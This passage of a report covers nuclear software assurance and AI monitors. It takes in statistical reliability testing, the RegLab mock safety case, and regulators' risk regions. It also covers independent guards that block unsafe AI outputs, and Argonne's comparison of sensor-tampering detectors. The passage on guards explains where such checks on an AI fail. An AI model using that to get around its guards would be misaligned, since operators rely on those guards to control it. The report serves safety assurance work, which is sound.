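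The second part is independent confidence building, in which a team with no ties to the supplier examines the finished product, preferably with different methods. For the most important systems, this includes rigorous static analysis. ONR also expects engineers to check for unwanted code by translating the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification. The whole system then runs on site for an extended period, for example 12 months, before the operator begins commissioning with the reactor active.

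If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, it may have missed others. The operator must therefore correct the known faults, re-examine the production process for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the checks to restore confidence.

ONR is also wary of multiplying the failure probabilities claimed for two computer-based systems. Despite significant research, it regards the independence of two complex programs as an open question. In experiments that Littlewood and Strigini reviewed, separately written programs failed together more often than expected by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. ONR therefore expects a simple hardware back-up where a function needs a failure probability below one in 10,000, although it will consider two different computer systems as a special case.

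### An American trial with 10,000 simulated accidents

Researchers in the United States tried statistical testing on a working control system at the Advanced Test Reactor in Idaho. The system controls an experimental loop of pressurised water that passes through the reactor core, and it trips the reactor if conditions in the loop become dangerous. Its designers had set a reliability goal of one failure in 10,000 demands.

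In *Development of A Statistical Testing Approach for Quantifying Safety-Related Digital System*, Chu, Varuttamaseni and colleagues (2017) took from the reactor's existing risk assessment the 200 most likely combinations of component failures that could start an accident in the loop. They drew 10,000 samples from these combinations, in proportion to how often each should occur. For each sample, a physics program calculated how temperature, pressure and flow would change. A test computer fed these values to the real control equipment and recorded whether it signalled a trip in time.

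The first run produced 27 late trips, 964 early ones and one apparent failure to trip. The researchers repeated that scenario 100 times without reproducing the apparent failure, and attributed it to the test set-up. They then removed artificial noise from the inputs, calibrated the equipment more accurately and ran all 10,000 scenarios again. This time 9,939 trips came within the expected window, 45 were late and 16 were early. After they corrected for small inaccuracies in the modules that carried the signals, only four trips were early and none were late.

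The researchers therefore counted no failures. They had assumed that every failure probability from zero to one was equally likely. On that assumption, their average estimate was one in 10,000, with a 5% chance that the true probability was higher than about three in 10,000. The average matched the goal, but the trial did not show with high confidence that the system met it. Showing this with 99% confidence would have taken 46,000 tests.

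The estimate depended more on how the researchers classified the odd results than on the number of tests. If they had counted the 45 late trips as failures, it would have been 4.6 in 1,000, or 46 times worse. They had reasons not to, since their time limit was stricter than the system's own requirement and they had traced the delays to known hardware errors. But they decided on the cause after seeing the results. A regulator relying on such a trial would want failure defined in advance.

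The sampling also concentrated most of the tests on a few scenarios. One pump failure scenario accounted for about 54% of the expected accidents, and therefore roughly 5,400 of the tests. This is right for estimating an overall failure rate, but it provides little evidence about unusual accidents. The researchers also simplified the set-up by replacing inputs to the control functions with dummy values, assuming this could not affect the protection functions.

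### Four assumptions, applied to machine learning

The zero-failure formula does not depend on how a system works internally, so the mathematics applies to a machine-learning model as well as to conventional software. But it relies on four assumptions: that tests resemble real demands in kind and frequency, that they are independent, that testers notice every failure, and that the system in use is the one they tested. Nuclear regulators doubt that anyone can yet estimate an AI component's probability of failure, and these assumptions help explain why doing so is difficult.

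Reactor engineers can make their tests fairly realistic because they have a list of the accidents that the protection system must handle, estimates of how often each will occur, and physics programs to simulate them. Engineers testing a model that reads surveillance pictures have no comparable list. Rain, cobwebs, new containers and a worker's unusual route all change the picture, and nobody knows how often each combination will occur. If an attacker chooses the inputs, past frequencies don't help predict them.

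Bishop and Povyakalo give an example of how much a wrong guess about the mix of demands can weaken a reliability claim. A system passes 3,000 tests spread over five kinds of demand, which supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that it fails on no more than one demand in a thousand. Only six of the tests, or 0.2%, are of the rarest kind. If that kind turns out to make up 10.2% of real demands, the same results support a claim of only about one in 25. Drift can weaken a test result in the same way if it changes the mix of demands after testing.

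Developers can allow for such a change by running extra tests. With 300 more tests of the rare kind, the worst case in the example improves to about one in 450. With 300 more of every kind, 1,500 in all, the original claim holds even if the frequencies shift by as much as ten percentage points. But developers can add tests only for kinds of input they have thought of.

Tests of a protection system are easy to make independent because the system resets after each trip and so starts every test in the same state. A model that processes each picture separately, with no memory of earlier ones, can also meet this requirement. The problem is usually the data. Ten thousand frames from one camera on one afternoon show nearly the same scene and may count as only a handful of independent tests. Pictures that developers used to train the model or choose its alarm setting are also not a fair test of it.

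Testers also need to know the right answer for every test. In a simulated reactor accident the right answer is a trip, but the Idaho researchers still had trouble deciding what counted as a failure. A model that looks for hidden defects in metal is harder to check, because somebody may have to cut the component open. If the people who label the test pictures make one mistake in a thousand, testers cannot use those labels to show a failure rate of one in 10,000 unless someone finds and corrects the mistakes.

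The last assumption is that the system stays the same. A frozen model can satisfy this as well as any other program. After each retraining, though, a developer claiming a failure rate of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence would need another 46,000 tests. Monthly retraining would mean more than half a million tests a year.

Without a complete specification to check a machine-learning model against, developers also have less of the evidence that regulators require in addition to testing. Statistical tests were one of several kinds of evidence at Sizewell B, but developers of a machine-learning model would have to rely on them much more, even though the tests' assumptions are harder to meet for such a model.

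### Can experience replace tests?

Developers may reply that these test numbers are too high because they ignore prior evidence, such as a company's ten earlier reliable products or software that has run for years without trouble. The simplest version of the calculation that the Idaho researchers used can include this evidence by counting it as a number of failure-free tests already passed. To claim a failure probability of one in 10,000 at 99% confidence after only 4,600 new tests, an operator would need prior evidence worth about 41,400 more.

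A developer's good record rarely gives that much confidence. If a method has succeeded on all *n* projects so far, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will succeed on the next at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), assuming no earlier knowledge of the method and projects that are truly alike. After ten successes, the chance of failure on the next project is one in twelve. They also found that combining a good record with a long test gives more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

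Experience with the product itself is stronger evidence, provided that it comes from the same use. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, consider a client who has logged about 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use it in a critical role. The hours count only if the future inputs have a distribution identical to that of the past ones and the logs captured every failure. Ladkin and Littlewood require identical distributions because some software has a maintenance mode that a particular combination of inputs switches on. If that combination never occurred in the old use but sometimes occurs in the new one, the software will fail there despite its failure-free record.

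Hidden dependencies can also spoil the comparison. Ladkin and Littlewood describe software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on GPS signals at all. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working as intended.

British practice gives operating experience a limited role. In research commissioned by ONR, inspectors said they had accepted "proven in use" arguments when the same system had run for years at the same plant, mostly at older sites where replacement was hard to justify. They gave little credit to experience with similar software in similar uses, because a program can fail suddenly on one particular set of inputs. EDF Energy (2024), which now runs Sizewell B, lists prior use as one of eleven possible confidence-building measures for bought-in devices, alongside static analysis and black-box testing.

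Some kinds of evidence about AI monitors can accumulate very quickly. The 1,400 safeguards cameras, at the assumed rate of one picture a minute, would produce about two million pictures a day. Nearly all would be harmless, so inspectors could soon get a good estimate of the false-alarm rate if they checked the alarms and allowed for the similarity between successive pictures. But the pictures might include no thefts, in which case they would provide no evidence about misses, and the operator would still depend on staged events to measure those.

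A more dependable way to reduce the number of tests is to claim less reliability for the software. Chu and colleagues found that failures of the Idaho control system added little to the risk of core damage, because the reactor's main protection system backs it up, and concluded that fewer tests could have been enough. At Britain's Dungeness B station, engineers needed to show only that a data processing and control system would fail no more than once in a hundred demands, and 395 failure-free tests gave them 98% confidence. An AI developer could realistically run that many varied tests, but simpler equipment would have to provide the rest of the protection.

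## An AI monitor for a power plant: the regulators' trial safety case

In October 2025 about 30 regulators, plant operators, suppliers and technologists met in Toronto to examine an imaginary AI monitor for a nuclear power plant. The workshop was part of RegLab, a project of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) that brings together organisations from seven countries, according to OECD NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*. RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and industry work through a possible use of a new technology before a company applies to use it. A pilot had dealt with AI that plans maintenance on its own and AI that writes safety documents (OECD NEA, 2025). The first full cycle dealt with live data from a running plant.

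### The claims and the missing evidence

The imaginary monitor reads many sensors and flags behaviour that differs from what operators expect. The participants gave it four purposes: to detect faults early, to track the plant's risk as conditions change, to schedule maintenance according to risk, and to justify running the plant closer to its operating limits.

Running the plant closer to its limits is by far the most demanding use of the monitor. Those limits, on quantities such as temperature and pressure, leave a margin between normal operation and danger. Operators can investigate a warning, but if they give up some of the margin because the monitor has reported nothing unusual, they are relying on it not to have missed a fault.

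The participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection and examined it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). They thought such a monitor could improve safety margins, reveal faults sooner and cut costs. Because the monitor was hypothetical, nobody had measured its false-alarm or detection rate. The exercise could show what evidence a safety case would need, but not whether a real monitor could supply it.

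Much of the missing evidence concerned data. Participants wanted independent checks of the data, records that auditors could trace, and strict limits to keep the AI from operating outside the conditions it was trained on. Good data are scarce because, as Adelard notes, plant faults and sensor failures make up a tiny fraction of real records. Simulators can produce more examples, but every simulator simplifies the plant, and nobody can predict how small differences in the data will change the trained model.

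Setting aside part of the data for testing, as developers usually do, does not solve the problem. If the records contain no leak at low power, the monitor never learns to recognise one and the test does not include one. The monitor can get an excellent score and still miss the first such leak.

The participants also lacked agreed methods for judging the evidence. They recommended working groups to write guidance on verifying and validating AI, on the practical limits of its use and on managing the remaining risk through defence in depth, according to OECD NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*. They also warned that live data might give regulators access to the same information as operators, which could shift legal responsibility.

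### Why an explanation is not enough

The participants wanted AI systems to be able to "show their working" by giving reasons that an auditor could check. Explanations can reveal that a model reaches correct answers by relying on irrelevant details. Adelard gives the example of a medical model that is supposed to find abnormalities in X-ray images but learns to recognise the hospital's name, because most of the positive examples came from that hospital. If engineers found a plant monitor relying on a similarly irrelevant detail, they could reject it before it did any harm.

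Even so, the participants concluded that explainability is not enough where failure would have serious safety consequences. An explanation may itself be wrong, and Adelard does not think current methods produce explanations that are both correct and understandable to operators. Many models also give a confidence score with each answer, but there is little evidence that a score of 99% means a 99% chance of being right, so engineers should not use these scores in reliability calculations.

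A more basic problem is that operators can examine an explanation only when they have an output to question. If the monitor misses a fault, it raises no alarm, so operators have no reason to ask why. A convincing explanation of one alarm is also no evidence of how many other faults the monitor would miss.

The participants therefore insisted on defence in depth for high-stakes decisions. A physics model or fixed rules could corroborate the AI's output, or the AI could supplement a conventional analysis that engineers would do anyway.

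### The regulators' four regions

In September 2024 the nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles for AI, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (CNSC, ONR and NRC, 2024). The paper helps developers judge how much scrutiny to expect, though it is not formal guidance. It sorts uses of AI into four regions, according to how serious a failure would be and how independently the AI acts.

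| | AI informs or advises people | AI acts with little or no human intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Failure could significantly affect safety or security | Region three, such as aids to maintaining safety systems | Region four, such as control and protection algorithms |
| Failure has minimal or no effect on safety or security | Region one, with the most freedom to deploy | Region two, with less time to correct faults |

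The two regions in the upper row differ mainly in how much time people have to check the AI's output. In region three, people can verify the output before anyone acts on it. In region four, they can't do so within a reasonable time, so either the AI has to work or sturdier equipment has to cope with its failure.

The RegLab monitor is effectively in region four if a warning leaves operators two minutes to decide and they have no other way of checking it. This is true even though a person makes the decision and the monitor only gives information, which appears to place it on the left of the table.

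Its consequences are also easy to underestimate. The regulators describe an AI tool that analyses maintenance data from a plant's turbines, which are not part of the reactor's safety systems, and recommends less maintenance. The turbines then have more unexpected shutdowns, each of which can trip the reactor and place another demand on the protection system. An operator who used the RegLab monitor to schedule maintenance would have to look for similar chains of events.

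The regulators prefer the simplest suitable technology because engineers can analyse more of the ways it can fail. For a plant monitor, this means first finding out what fixed alarm limits and physics calculations can detect. AI is easier to justify for detecting what they miss, such as small changes across dozens of sensors when no single reading crosses its limit.

The regulators also said that no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component within a system. A developer can still run thousands of tests without a failure, as engineers did for Sizewell B, but the failure probability estimated from those tests depends on assumptions that AI components rarely meet. The regulators concluded that confidence may have to come from the design of the system around the AI.

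### Work since 2024

Later regulatory work has not supplied the missing method. Adelard concluded in March 2026 that nobody can show AI components to be as reliable as conventional technology. Even if an AI monitor failed very rarely, its operator could not prove it to the standard that regulators require.

ONR was more encouraging a month later. After studying two proposed uses of machine learning to interpret images, it found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with Britain's existing rules. But those rules set goals, and an operator must still show that a particular system meets them. ONR also suggested that operators might need extra protective measures during early use, until they understood the risks better. ONR (2026) says it will share its findings with industry on subjects including assurance and the place of AI in existing safety cases.

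NRC (2026) describes a graded approach to deciding how closely to examine systems that monitor the condition of equipment. The grade depends on four factors: how much the equipment matters to the plant's risk; whether the monitor describes, diagnoses or predicts; what would happen if it failed; and how well proven the technology is. The grade helps a regulator decide how much evidence to demand, but it does not estimate how often the monitor will fail. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, is still developing a possible framework for monitors that use machine learning.

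It has also run an exercise similar to RegLab. In *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?*, Vilim, Munson and Dennis (2025) set out to prepare and evaluate a mock application for a safety-related use of AI. NRC's *Data Science and Artificial Intelligence Regulatory Applications Workshops* lists the subject as condition monitoring with machine learning and records a presentation of the draft report in March 2026.

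AI still falls far short of the reliability that nuclear process control requires. Bye (2026), in *AI and Operational Boundaries*, contrasts AI that gives correct answers 94% of the time with the required failure rate of around one in a million. The 94% is illustrative rather than measured, but an AI with that accuracy would fail about 60,000 times as often as allowed. Even a model that was right 99.9% of the time would fail about a thousand times as often as allowed. Bye notes that simpler machine-learning models are easier to validate than language models because they can give the same output for the same input. For any kind of AI, he asks how much the safety claim depends on it. If conventional systems work in parallel with the AI, the claim can depend on them instead.

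### Three claims that can justify an AI component

Adelard develops this idea into three claims, any of which could justify using an unreliable component. An operator can claim that the plant tolerates the AI's failures, that other parts of the system prevent those failures from causing harm, or that the AI removes larger risks than it introduces. The operator may need different claims for different hazards.

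A plant can tolerate an AI's failures if the AI has no influence on safety, or if every output it could produce is safe. For example, AI could adjust a process within a fixed range if engineers had shown that every combination of settings in that range was safe. A random number generator could also meet this condition, so the operator would still have to show that the AI did the job better than conventional equipment.

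This claim is plausible for a monitor that only gives early warning of faults. If the existing alarms, inspections and protection system continue to work as before, a missed fault leaves the plant no worse off than it was without the AI. But the claim depends on people as well as equipment. Operators who trust the monitor may check their gauges less often, and managers may cut inspections that now seem unnecessary. A missed fault can then leave the plant worse off than it was without the AI, even though the AI is not connected to the reactor.

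If a failure could cause harm, the company running the plant has to show that something else will prevent that harm. Often this is a person, but Adelard warns that organisations may use the human supervisor as a "liability sink", someone to blame for errors they had no good way of detecting. Supervision works only if the person can recognise a mistake and has time to bring the plant to a safe state. A conventional control panel helps because operators know its logic and can compare its instruments, but they cannot trace an AI monitor's reasoning in the same way.

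### How an independent guard limits the AI

An independent monitor, or guard, can provide automatic protection by watching the AI and intervening if necessary. Suppose an AI adjusts a valve in a cooling system. Engineers use a hazard analysis to find the safe valve positions, and tests to find the conditions in which the AI performs well. They then choose an operating range that meets both requirements. A simple interlock compares each of the AI's commands with this range and blocks any that fall outside it. If necessary, the interlock also moves the valve to a safe position or hands control to an operator.

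The interlock only has to rule out dangerous valve positions, not find the best one. Engineers can therefore build it without AI, assure it by conventional methods and base the safety claim on it. They still have to choose how tightly to restrict the AI. A narrow range of allowed positions is easier to defend but leaves the AI less room to improve on conventional control.

Guards can also check the AI's inputs. For example, a guard might suspend the monitor during plant start-up if developers trained the AI only on data from steady operation. A guard can easily check whether each sensor reading is within a set range. Recognising an unfamiliar combination of ordinary readings is much harder, and a guard that does this usually has to be trained on the same data as the AI, so it may fail in the same cases. Guards that check the AI's internal state have a similar weakness, because they often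 depend on a confidence score that the AI itself produces.

Engineers cannot build an effective output guard if they cannot define unsafe outputs in terms that a simpler system can check. This is a serious problem with AI that plans long sequences of actions, because each step may be harmless while the whole sequence is dangerous. In that case, a guard could only watch the plant and react once the plant was approaching an unsafe state. A guard also cannot help if the plant has no safe state or cannot reach one in time.

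The RegLab monitor has a different problem: in its simplest form it outputs only an alarm or no alarm, and a guard could not reject either as out of range. To recognise that the monitor had missed a fault, the guard would have to know that the fault was present, in which case it could raise the alarm itself and the plant would not need the AI.

Engineers can still add other protection alongside the monitor. A physics model could calculate the expected coolant temperature from the reactor's power and flow, and raise a separate alarm if the measured temperature differed. The protection system could keep its fixed trip settings, which the AI would be unable to change. But these defences catch only the faults their designers provided for. They help less with the subtle faults that only the AI can detect, which are the best reason for having it.

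An operator who wants to run closer to the plant's limits can make the safety argument without the AI if the physics model and the protection system are enough to justify a smaller margin. Otherwise, the argument depends on a component whose failure probability nobody can quantify.

Using the same monitor at many plants adds the risk of common-cause failure, since every copy would miss the same fault. Developers could train each copy on different data, or on the same data in a different order. Adelard cautions that these variations have unpredictable effects and that each version would need its own tests. Mistakes in the requirements or the training data could still affect every version.

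### When the AI removes larger risks

British operators must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable. An operator may therefore be able to justify AI that sometimes causes harm, if it prevents more harm and the remaining risk is tolerable. The three regulators give the example of a glove box, a sealed container in which workers handle hazardous material through built-in gloves. If AI does the handling, there may be a negligible risk that it will damage the container, but workers receive less radiation.

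An anomaly monitor could reduce risk by revealing faults before they place a demand on the protection system, but it could also increase risk, because false alarms may lead operators to shut down the reactor needlessly. In an invented example, a plant averages one unplanned shutdown a year. A monitor gives enough warning to avoid 40% of these, which prevents 0.4 shutdowns a year. It also raises 100 false alarms a year, and operators respond to one in 200 of them by shutting down the reactor. That adds 0.5 shutdowns a year, so the total rises from 1 to 1.1.

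This plant would benefit only if the monitor raised fewer than 80 false alarms a year. If the monitor checked each of 1,000 sensors once a minute, it would make about 526 million judgements a year, so its false-alarm rate would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Detectors would have to be tested to find out whether they can achieve such rates. A real comparison would also have to include the severity of the faults, since avoiding one serious accident could be worth many needless shutdowns.

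The operator could not easily use this argument to justify running closer to the limits, because the main benefit would be commercial. Producing extra electricity does not count as reducing nuclear risk.

### Retraining and continuous learning

Any claim the operator relies on is about the version of the monitor that the safety case describes. When engineers correct conventional software, they trace which functions the change could affect and retest them. They can't do this with most machine-learning models, because retraining can change the response to any input. Even training on the same data in a different order can produce a significantly different model.

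Suppose a monitor misses a worn pump bearing. Its developers add recordings of worn bearings to the training data and retrain the monitor. The new version detects the bearing but no longer detects a leaking valve that the old one did. Nothing about the change suggested a problem with valves, so the developers would discover the new error only if they repeated the valve tests. They therefore have to repeat all the tests, not just the pump tests. If the tests reveal new kinds of failure, the developers must also revise the hazard analysis.

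If developers keep adjusting the model until it passes the same tests, it may work well on those tests and little else. They therefore need fresh test data, which are scarce for rare faults. They also need exact records of the data, the training process and each version of the model, so that they can reproduce the version that the regulator accepted.

Drift can make new tests necessary even if nobody has changed the model, for instance when a replacement pump alters the plant's normal vibration. Moving the model to another place can also make new tests necessary. The three regulators warn that a camera system that detects fires in an auxiliary building may not work as well in a room full of safety equipment.

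Engineers can limit the work by dividing the AI into smaller modules with separate functions. The regulators favour this because engineers can isolate a fault in one module. If the pump and valve modules are fully separate, retraining the pump module should leave the valve module unchanged, although engineers would still have to check how the two work together. However, separate modules may miss patterns that run across the whole plant.

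Continuous learning updates a monitor on new data while it is in service, which can help it keep up with drift. But the monitor soon differs from the version that passed the tests, and testers cannot predict how it will change, because that depends on data the plant has not yet produced. Adelard would therefore restrict continuous learning to uses where the plant can tolerate anything the AI might end up doing.

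Learning during operation is particularly awkward for anomaly detection. If a bearing wears out over several months, the monitor may gradually learn to treat the growing vibration as normal instead of reporting it as a fault. With a frozen model, engineers can collect the new data, decide which changes are harmless, and retrain and test a new version before they install it. The plant has to rely on the old version until then, so its operators also need a way to tell when it is out of date.

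## Argonne's test of attack detectors at a fixed false-alarm rate

The RegLab monitor was hypothetical, so nobody could count its false alarms. Benjamin Blakely of Argonne National Laboratory has tested 11 real detectors, which look for signs that an attacker has tampered with a plant's sensor readings or commands. In *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* (2026), he ran them on data from a simulated chemical plant and a real loop of molten sodium, and measured how many tampered readings each one flagged while its false alarms stayed within a fixed limit. Most did worse on the real loop, and the neural networks did worst.

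### Two processes and the same simulated attacks

Argonne's sodium loop, the Mechanisms Engineering Test Loop, can run at up to about 650°C. It has no nuclear core and is smaller than a reactor, but in *A Comprehensive AI-Driven Cybersecurity Framework for Advanced Nuclear Reactor Control Systems*, Blakely, Li and colleagues (2025) consider its sensors and controls a realistic stand-in for those of a sodium-cooled reactor. The loop supplied 143 channels of data, each a sensor reading or a control setting. The simulator, which models a chemical plant called the Tennessee Eastman process, supplied 53. Researchers have used the Tennessee Eastman process to compare detectors for about three decades.

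Blakely altered copies of data recorded during normal running rather than attacking either system, so he knew exactly what the readings would have been without the attack. The attacks fell into nine classes, including slow sensor drift, artificial oscillations, replays of old readings and small changes to settings that could pass for an operator's. The simulator lacks the equipment for two classes, so the comparison covers the other seven.

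Each attack had four levels of severity, defined relative to each channel's allowed range. Level one stays close to the channel's usual variation, and level four can exceed the allowed range. Blakely mainly reports results for level two, where altered values spread well beyond the usual ones but stay within the allowed range. On one simulator channel, for example, the altered values varied about three times as much as normal readings.

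Level two matters because readings stay within the fixed limit that triggers a conventional alarm. Blakely tried such an alarm on the sodium loop. It never raised a false alarm, but it detected almost no attacks at level two, and even at level four its median detection rate across the attack classes was only 11%.

The 11 detectors belong to four families:

| Family | Detectors | What raises the score |
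|---|---|---|
| Classical | Hotelling's T², principal component reconstruction, isolation forest, change-point detection | Readings far from the normal pattern, or abrupt changes |
| Neural | Autoencoder, LSTM forecaster | Readings that a neural network reconstructs or predicts badly |
| Dependency | Bayesian network, correlation-based detector | Broken statistical relationships between channels |
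| Causal | DYNOTEARS, NTS-NOTEARS, PCMCI+ | Changes in the estimated pattern of cause and effect between channels |

Blakely trained each detector only on unaltered data from the process it would monitor, and kept its settings the same for both processes.

### From a false-alarm rate to alarms per day

Blakely chose the alarm budget before seeing any results. To convert a false-alarm rate *f* into a daily number, an operator needs to know only how many seconds, *s*, pass between the detector's decisions:

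false alarms per day = *f* × 86,400 / *s*

A detector that decides every 30 seconds makes 2,880 decisions a day. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% produces about three false alarms a day, and a rate of 1% produces about 29. If the detector decided every second, the 0.1% rate would produce about 86 a day.

Whether a control room can cope with three alarms a day depends on how many others it gets. EEMUA 191, a guide for the process industries, recommends an average of no more than one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation, according to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*. That allows 144 a day from all sources, so three would use up 2% of the allowance and 29 would use up a fifth.

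It also depends on what staff have to do when the alarm sounds. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, a page from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, advises that every alarm should have a defined response. Three false alarms a day are a nuisance if staff only have to compare a few readings with a second instrument, but far too many if the response sometimes leads to a shutdown. The invented plant in the RegLab discussion benefited from its monitor only if it had fewer than 80 false alarms a year, and a rate of 0.1% here would produce about 1,050.

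Running several detectors side by side produces more false alarms. Four detectors with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% each could produce up to 12 false alarms a day in total. To keep the total at three, the operator would have to lower each detector's rate to 0.025%, and each would then detect fewer attacks.

The budget also limits the share of decisions that are false alarms, rather than the number of interruptions. The LSTM forecaster judges readings in batches and makes only about one decision for every 20 that some other detectors make. At 0.1%, it would raise a false alarm about once a week. An operator who cared only about the number of interruptions could run it at 2%, where it might detect more attacks, so the common budget may put it at a slight disadvantage.

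### Why a good average can hide a useless detector

Researchers more often judge detectors by their performance across all alarm settings. They plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the setting moves from strict to loose, then measure the area under this receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve (AUC) equals the chance that a randomly chosen attacked reading scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

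False-alarm rates up to 0.1% cover a thousandth of the graph's width, so that part of the curve can add at most 0.001 to the AUC. Nearly all of the AUC comes from settings that would produce too many false alarms for any control room.

Suppose that two detectors both have an AUC of 0.90. The first scores 10% of normal readings above every attacked reading and the rest below all attacked readings, so it cannot flag any attacked reading without also flagging 10% of the normal ones, or 288 a day. The second scores 80% of attacked readings above every normal reading and cannot tell the other 20% from normal (AUC = 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), so it can detect 80% of attacked readings with no false alarms.

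The sodium loop gave similar results. The autoencoder had an AUC of 0.97 for attacks that forced readings outside their usual range, but at level two and a 0.1% false-alarm rate, neither neural detector flagged more than 10% of the attacked readings.

Argonne's earlier work relied on the AUC. *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Testbed for Nuclear Infrastructure* (Blakely, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared four detectors on data from the same loop and reported average AUCs from 0.580 for the autoencoder to 0.785 for change-point detection. It suggested that attacks with an AUC of 0.90 to 0.95 were obvious enough to justify autonomous defensive action. The first invented detector would meet that standard but couldn't detect anything at an acceptable false-alarm rate. The study's default alarm settings were also loose. Its neural detectors fired whenever their error exceeded the 85th percentile of training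 errors, so they would flag about 15% of normal readings, or about 432 false alarms a day at one decision every 30 seconds.

### What happened to the scores on the real loop

The table gives the share of attacked readings that the best detector in each family flagged, at level two and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. The first figure in each cell is for the simulator and the second is for the sodium loop. The table omits replays, for which every family scored zero on both processes.

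| Attack class | Classical | Neural | Dependency | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillating flow | 1.00 → 0.06 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.84 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 0.04 |
| Changes resembling an operator's | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.01 → 0.12 | 0.01 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.65 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.95 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Physically consistent changes | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.41 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 0.83 → 0.09 |
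| Degraded sensor precision | 1.00 → 1.00 | 0.79 → 0.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.07 |
| Sensor drift | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 0.10 | 1.00 → 0.02 | 1.00 → 0.17 |

On the simulator, the classical detectors scored 1.00 on six of the seven classes. On the real loop, they still scored 1.00 on five of those six, but only 0.06 on oscillating flow. The neural detectors' average over the seven classes fell from 0.49 on the simulator to 0.04 on the loop. An engineer who had tested only on the simulator would have expected the autoencoder or the LSTM forecaster to catch every reading affected by sensor drift, but on the loop the better of the two caught one in ten.

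The scores of 1.00 somewhat overstate the classical family's performance. The table reports the best detector for each attack, which may differ from row to row, but an operator has to choose a detector before knowing which attack will come. The classical family also had four chances to produce a high score, compared with two for the neural family.

Replays are hard to catch because they reuse genuine plant readings, so a detector that looks for abnormal data has little to find. Their average AUC in the 2025 study was 0.64, which again gives too favourable an impression of detection. An operator worried about replays would need a different kind of protection, such as a check on the source and time of each reading.

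The detectors' ranking carried over from the simulator to the loop better than their scores did. Kendall's coefficient, a measure of agreement between two rankings, is 1 if they match and 0 if they are unrelated. Here it was 0.54 at the 0.1% false-alarm budget, with about 22% of detector pairs in the opposite order. Blakely claims only a positive association, because the result is not statistically significant under some reasonable ways of calculating it, such as using level two alone.

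An engineer could therefore use a simulator, with some caution, to decide which detectors to try first. But a simulator score cannot serve as the detection rate in an assurance case, and the top-ranked detector is of little use if every detector scores close to zero. The choice of test attacks also matters, because rankings agreed less between two attack classes on the same process (typically 0.42 on the loop and 0.48 on the simulator) than between the two processes for the same class (0.60).

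### Detectors that measure different quantities

Change-point detection had an AUC of 1.000 on four of the attack classes on the loop but failed on two others. It measures how fast readings change, so a wrong but steady reading does not raise its score. Its AUC was 0.50 for physically consistent changes, the same as guessing. For attacks that forced readings outside their usual range, its AUC was about 0.44, worse than guessing, because the detector scored the attacked readings as changing more slowly than normal ones.

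Detectors that compare each reading with its normal level had no such trouble with out-of-range readings. Principal component reconstruction had an AUC of 1.00 and Hotelling's T² had 0.99. Using either of them alongside change-point detection would cover a plant against this attack. Two detectors that both measured rates of change would probably both miss it, which would be a common-cause failure even if different companies had written the two programs.

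An average over all attacks hides this weakness because four perfect scores outweigh two failures. Engineers therefore need the result for each class of attack, and should choose a second detector that catches what the first one misses, even if its average is lower. Blakely and colleagues also tried a system based on physical laws, such as the conservation of energy, which adds another independent quantity to check. It can catch readings that look normal individually but could not all be true at once.

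### Limits of the experiment

The simulator models a chemical plant and the loop carries sodium, so Blakely cannot say how much of the drop comes from leaving the simulator and how much from the change of process. He narrowed the difference by altering only the kinds of channel that both have, such as temperatures, pressures, flows and the commands that control them.

The same settings can also have unequal effects. The causal detectors and the Bayesian network were too slow to handle every channel, so they used between 20 and 30. Thirty channels are 57% of the simulator's total but only 21% of the loop's, and a detector can't flag an altered channel it doesn't receive. The two neural networks were small, and Blakely did not tune them to either process. Their low scores are a reason to doubt untested claims for neural detectors, but they don't show that a larger or better tuned network would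 also score poorly.

Blakely tested the detectors on data from the same period as their training data, inserting attacks into hours whose normal version each detector had already trained on. A flexible model can fit its training data closely and then raise false alarms on new, harmless data, so the false-alarm rate in later months could be higher than the one he measured. He did not measure the size of this effect. The results are therefore no evidence about drift. They also provide little evidence about start-up or shutdown, since 96% of the segments in the loop's record were steady running. Blakely expects models that learn more complex patterns to do better while a plant is changing state, but nobody has tested this on the loop.

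The simulated attacker followed a fixed plan, so the measured rates do not apply to a real attacker who learns how the detector responds and adjusts. The control system also did not react to the attacks, because Blakely altered the data after the plant had recorded them. A live controller would have tried to correct some of the disturbances, which could have made them easier or harder to detect.

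Finally, the scores count readings, not attacks. An hour contains 120 readings. If a detector flags 6% of attacked readings and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one alarm during an hour-long attack with a probability of

1 − 0.94¹²⁰ ≈ 99.9%

But a detector that misses 94% of attacks and flags every reading in the other 6% also scores 0.06, so the published score does not show how many attacks a detector catches. Raising one alarm in an hour is also weak evidence of detection, because a device that flagged 0.1% of readings at random would do so in 11% of attacks. For an assurance case, testers would need to count attacks detected rather than readings flagged, record how long each attack went unnoticed, and use the same rule to count false alarms.

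Counting attacks rather than readings would also show how small the sample may be. In the April slides *Physics-Bounded Robustness Evaluation of Anomaly Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, Blakely (2026) planned 50 one-hour attacks for each test. By the formula used for Sizewell B, catching all 50 would show with 95% confidence only that the detector misses at most about 6% of such attacks. The thousands of readings in those hours add little, as with successive frames from one camera.

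### A larger benchmark with real faults

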